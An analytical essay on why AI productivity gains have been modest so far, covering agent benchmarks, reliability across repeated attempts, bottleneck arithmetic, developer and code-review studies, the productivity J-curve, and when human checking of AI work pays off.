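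The Remote Labor Index tests agents on paid projects from freelance platforms. The best agent completed 2.5% of them to a professional standard in late 2025 and less than 5% in mid-2026, according to HCAMag's *Your AI agent isn’t as capable as you think, research finds*. These results are weaker evidence of a lasting limit than they seem, because slow gains at very low scores often come just before fast ones, as they did on FrontierMath, and developers have released several stronger models since June.

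An average score also doesn't show whether a model succeeds on the same tasks every time. On TaxBench, a set of questions from real tax work, GPT-5.5 Pro was right about 78% of the time on a single attempt, but it got all five of five attempts right on only about 29% of the questions. If it had answered the same 78% of questions correctly every time, the second figure would also be 78%. We would expect 29% if the model had a separate 78% chance of being right on each attempt at every question (0.78⁵ ≈ 0.29). A tax adviser using such a model can't learn which questions to trust it with and has to check every answer.

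*AI's Reliability Gap* argues that such inconsistency is much of the reason AI's economic effect has been small so far. The essay notes that Epoch AI's index uses a model's highest score on each benchmark, so it measures models at their best, while users get their typical performance. This is a fair criticism of using the index to predict economic effects. But many of the essay's examples are of models from the first half of 2026, and it says that nobody can yet predict with confidence how fast reliability will improve.

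### The slowest steps

Even perfect work from a model speeds up only the part of a job that the model does. Suppose a job takes ten hours and AI does six hours' worth of it ten times faster. Those six hours shrink to 36 minutes, but the other four stay, so the whole job takes 4.6 hours and goes about 2.2 times faster. If s is the speed-up of the part that AI does, then

speed-up of the whole job = 1 / (0.4 + 0.6 / s)

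An AI that is 100 times faster brings the total only to about 2.5, and no value of s can take it any higher. Taking on more of the job helps much more than doing the same part faster, and time spent checking quickly eats up the gain:

| Part done by AI | Speed-up of that part | Checking AI's work | Total time | Speed-up of the whole job |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 of 10 hours | 10 times | None | 4.6 hours | 2.2 times |
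| 6 of 10 hours | 100 times | None | 4.1 hours | 2.5 times |
| 6 of 10 hours | 10 times | 2 hours | 6.6 hours | 1.5 times |
| 9 of 10 hours | 10 times | None | 1.9 hours | 5.3 times |

*Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026), the largest study of this effect in software, covers more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site for storing and sharing code. It uses records of when these developers used AI tools to compare adopters with similar developers. Commits, or saved sets of changes, rose 40% with tools that complete lines of code. The cumulative increase was 140% with agents that work alongside the developer and 180% with agents that work alone.

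Most of that gain was lost before the software reached users. MIT Sloan reports smaller increases at the later stages, with 50% more projects and 30% more releases. In four large app stores, Demirer and colleagues found a moderate increase in new apps but no increase in total use.

They explain the pattern by how badly AI's work substitutes for people's. Economists measure this by the elasticity of substitution, which is zero if extra code is useless without more human work to go with it, and higher the more easily one replaces the other. The paper's estimate is 0.25. A simple formula with that elasticity and equal weights, in which both inputs start at 1, is

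output = ((code⁻³ + human work⁻³) / 2)^(−1/3)

With 2.8 times as much code and the same amount of human work, output would rise by 24%, and even unlimited code would raise it by only 26%. Kwa's formula for AI researchers, which has an elasticity of 1, would give a 67% rise for 2.8 times as much code. The actual rise in releases was much closer to 24%.

The study has limits that could bias its result in either direction. Developers chose when to start using AI, and some may have started because they were about to begin a busy project. Agents may save their work more often than people do, which would raise the number of commits without adding code. The paper is from May 2026, so some of the extra code may still lead to releases. Total app use depends on how much time people spend on their phones, and a better app can replace a worse one without changing the total, so flat use doesn't prove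 the new apps are worthless.

Research can lose its gains in the same way. Suppose a laboratory thinks of ten hypotheses a month and tests all ten. If AI helps it think of 20 and test 12, it gets 20% more results, while its backlog of untested hypotheses grows by eight a month. The backlog could even be a good sign if the laboratory is now testing the best of its 20 hypotheses instead of ten ordinary ones.

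### A company that doubled its output

The best-documented case of a bottleneck moving comes from a software company whose technology chief told its engineers in June 2025 to double their output with AI within a year. The measure was the number of merged pull requests (accepted code changes) per engineer. In *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review*, He, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) followed 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026. They compared each developer's output before and after first using AI, and accounted for company-wide trends by using colleagues whose AI use had not changed as a comparison group.

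In April 2026, the tenth month, output was nearly double its old level. Longer hours explain at most a fifth of the rise, and pull requests got larger, so developers were not simply splitting their work into smaller pieces. After strictly adjusting for other changes at the company, He and colleagues attribute a 1.5-fold increase to AI.

The extra work fell on code review. Each reviewer had to handle about twice as many pull requests, and automated reviewers soon covered more of them than people did. Human reviewers increasingly approved changes without comment. The share of changes that developers later reverted did not rise, nor did the number of later fixes. This suggests that quality held up, but reviewers who look less closely may find fewer faults, and some faults take a long time to appear.

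This company paid for unlimited use of AI tools, encouraged staff to experiment with them and treated skill with AI as a priority, so few companies could expect to do better. Its staff also knew which measure management was tracking. Developers chose when to adopt AI and how much to use it, so the exact size of the effect is uncertain. The study doesn't show whether customers got twice as much from the doubled output.

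People can slow agents down even at a company that builds them. *The Agent Workforce Kit* (Dominguez, 2026) summarises a study that Anthropic published in October about its own workforce. By August, agents were working six hours for every hour that employees worked. But in sessions where a person and Claude worked together, Claude was idle 80% of the time, waiting for the person to answer. Work inside AI companies has sped up despite such delays, and slow adoption can hardly explain the delays there.

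### The productivity J-curve

Economists who expect large gains later often point to the productivity J-curve. When a company adopts a technology that affects most of its work, it first has to invest in new procedures, training and organisation. Its accounts record the cost of this investment but not the value of what the company builds, so measured productivity falls at first and then rises once the investment pays off, forming a J on a chart.

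For example, a company with 100 employees might take ten of them off ordinary work for a year to rebuild its procedures around AI. Output would fall by 10% on the same payroll. If everyone then produces 30% more under the new procedures, measured productivity goes from 100 to 90 and then to 130, so first-year figures alone would make the technology look harmful.

Research that He and colleagues cite supports Cherny's point about computers: the large investments of the 1970s to 1990s raised productivity only where companies also reorganised work, taught new skills and let more people make decisions. Their own data partly fit this account. Developers' output rose by about 12% when they first used AI, with no initial dip, but most of the gain came from continued use.

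Better models, rather than learning, could have produced the rise, since Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6 during the study. The study found no clearly larger gain among AI users after any of three major releases, which favours learning as the cause. But the company's records don't show which model each person used, and the share of pull requests labelled as AI-written climbed fastest after Opus 4.5 came out.

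*AI's Reliability Gap* accepts that the J-curve is partly right but argues that it doesn't fully explain the results for programmers, who have already put considerable effort into fitting AI into their work yet release only modestly more software. The argument has some force, but programmers have mostly changed how they write code, and few companies have reorganised how they review it, decide what to build or sell the result. At the company He and colleagues studied, the gains were also concentrated in newer parts of the software, with almost none in the older parts, where adapting the code to AI would take the most work.

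The J-curve is hard to refute because its supporters can explain any disappointing result by saying that the gains are still to come. A fair test would follow companies that adopted AI early. If releases and revenue per employee catch up with the growth in code over the next few years, even at companies that keep the same model, the J-curve was right. If they catch up only when companies switch to a better model, the older models were the problem.

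### When a better model removes the bottleneck

The bottleneck in the ten-hour job disappears if a new model can do the remaining four hours of work. This can happen quite suddenly, because a model's weakest skill may improve faster than its strongest. Morris and colleagues compare two Google models with people on competition mathematics and visual puzzles. Gemini 2.5 Pro was 2 standard deviations above the human average in mathematics and 1 below it on the puzzles. Gemini 3 Pro gained 0.3 standard deviations in mathematics and 1.5 on the puzzles, which put it above the human average on both. The gain on the puzzles would matter far more for a job that needs both skills.

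When AI takes over only part of a bottleneck, the bottleneck often remains. *Does the AI Reviewer Alleviate or Aggravate the Maintenance Burden?* (2026) studies open-source projects that began using GitHub's Copilot for code review, the step that slowed the company above. Maintainers ended up reviewing about 10% more pull requests, with 14% more comments on each. Changes that people wrote and Copilot reviewed were merged sooner, but bots submitted more and larger changes, which people still had to deal with.

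The saving comes when people can stop checking. That makes sense once

chance of a failure × cost of missing it < cost of a check

Suppose checking a piece of work takes 20 minutes and repairing a missed fault takes ten hours. At a 5% failure rate, skipping the check adds an average of 30 minutes of repairs, so checking saves time. At a 3% failure rate, skipping it adds only 18 minutes, so the check is no longer worth doing. An improvement of two percentage points, which would hardly show on a test, removes the whole step. If repairing a missed fault takes 1,000 hours, as it might in a bank's payment system, the failure rate has to fall below about 0.03% before the check can be dropped.

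Epoch AI reached this point with its basic charts, and a company could reach it with routine code long before it would trust a model to change how it handles customers' money. Other steps take the same time however good the model's work is. If a biologist's cells take three weeks to grow, they still take three weeks when AI has designed the experiment perfectly. A better model can help her only by choosing experiments so well that she needs fewer, or by predicting some results accurately enough that she can skip the test.
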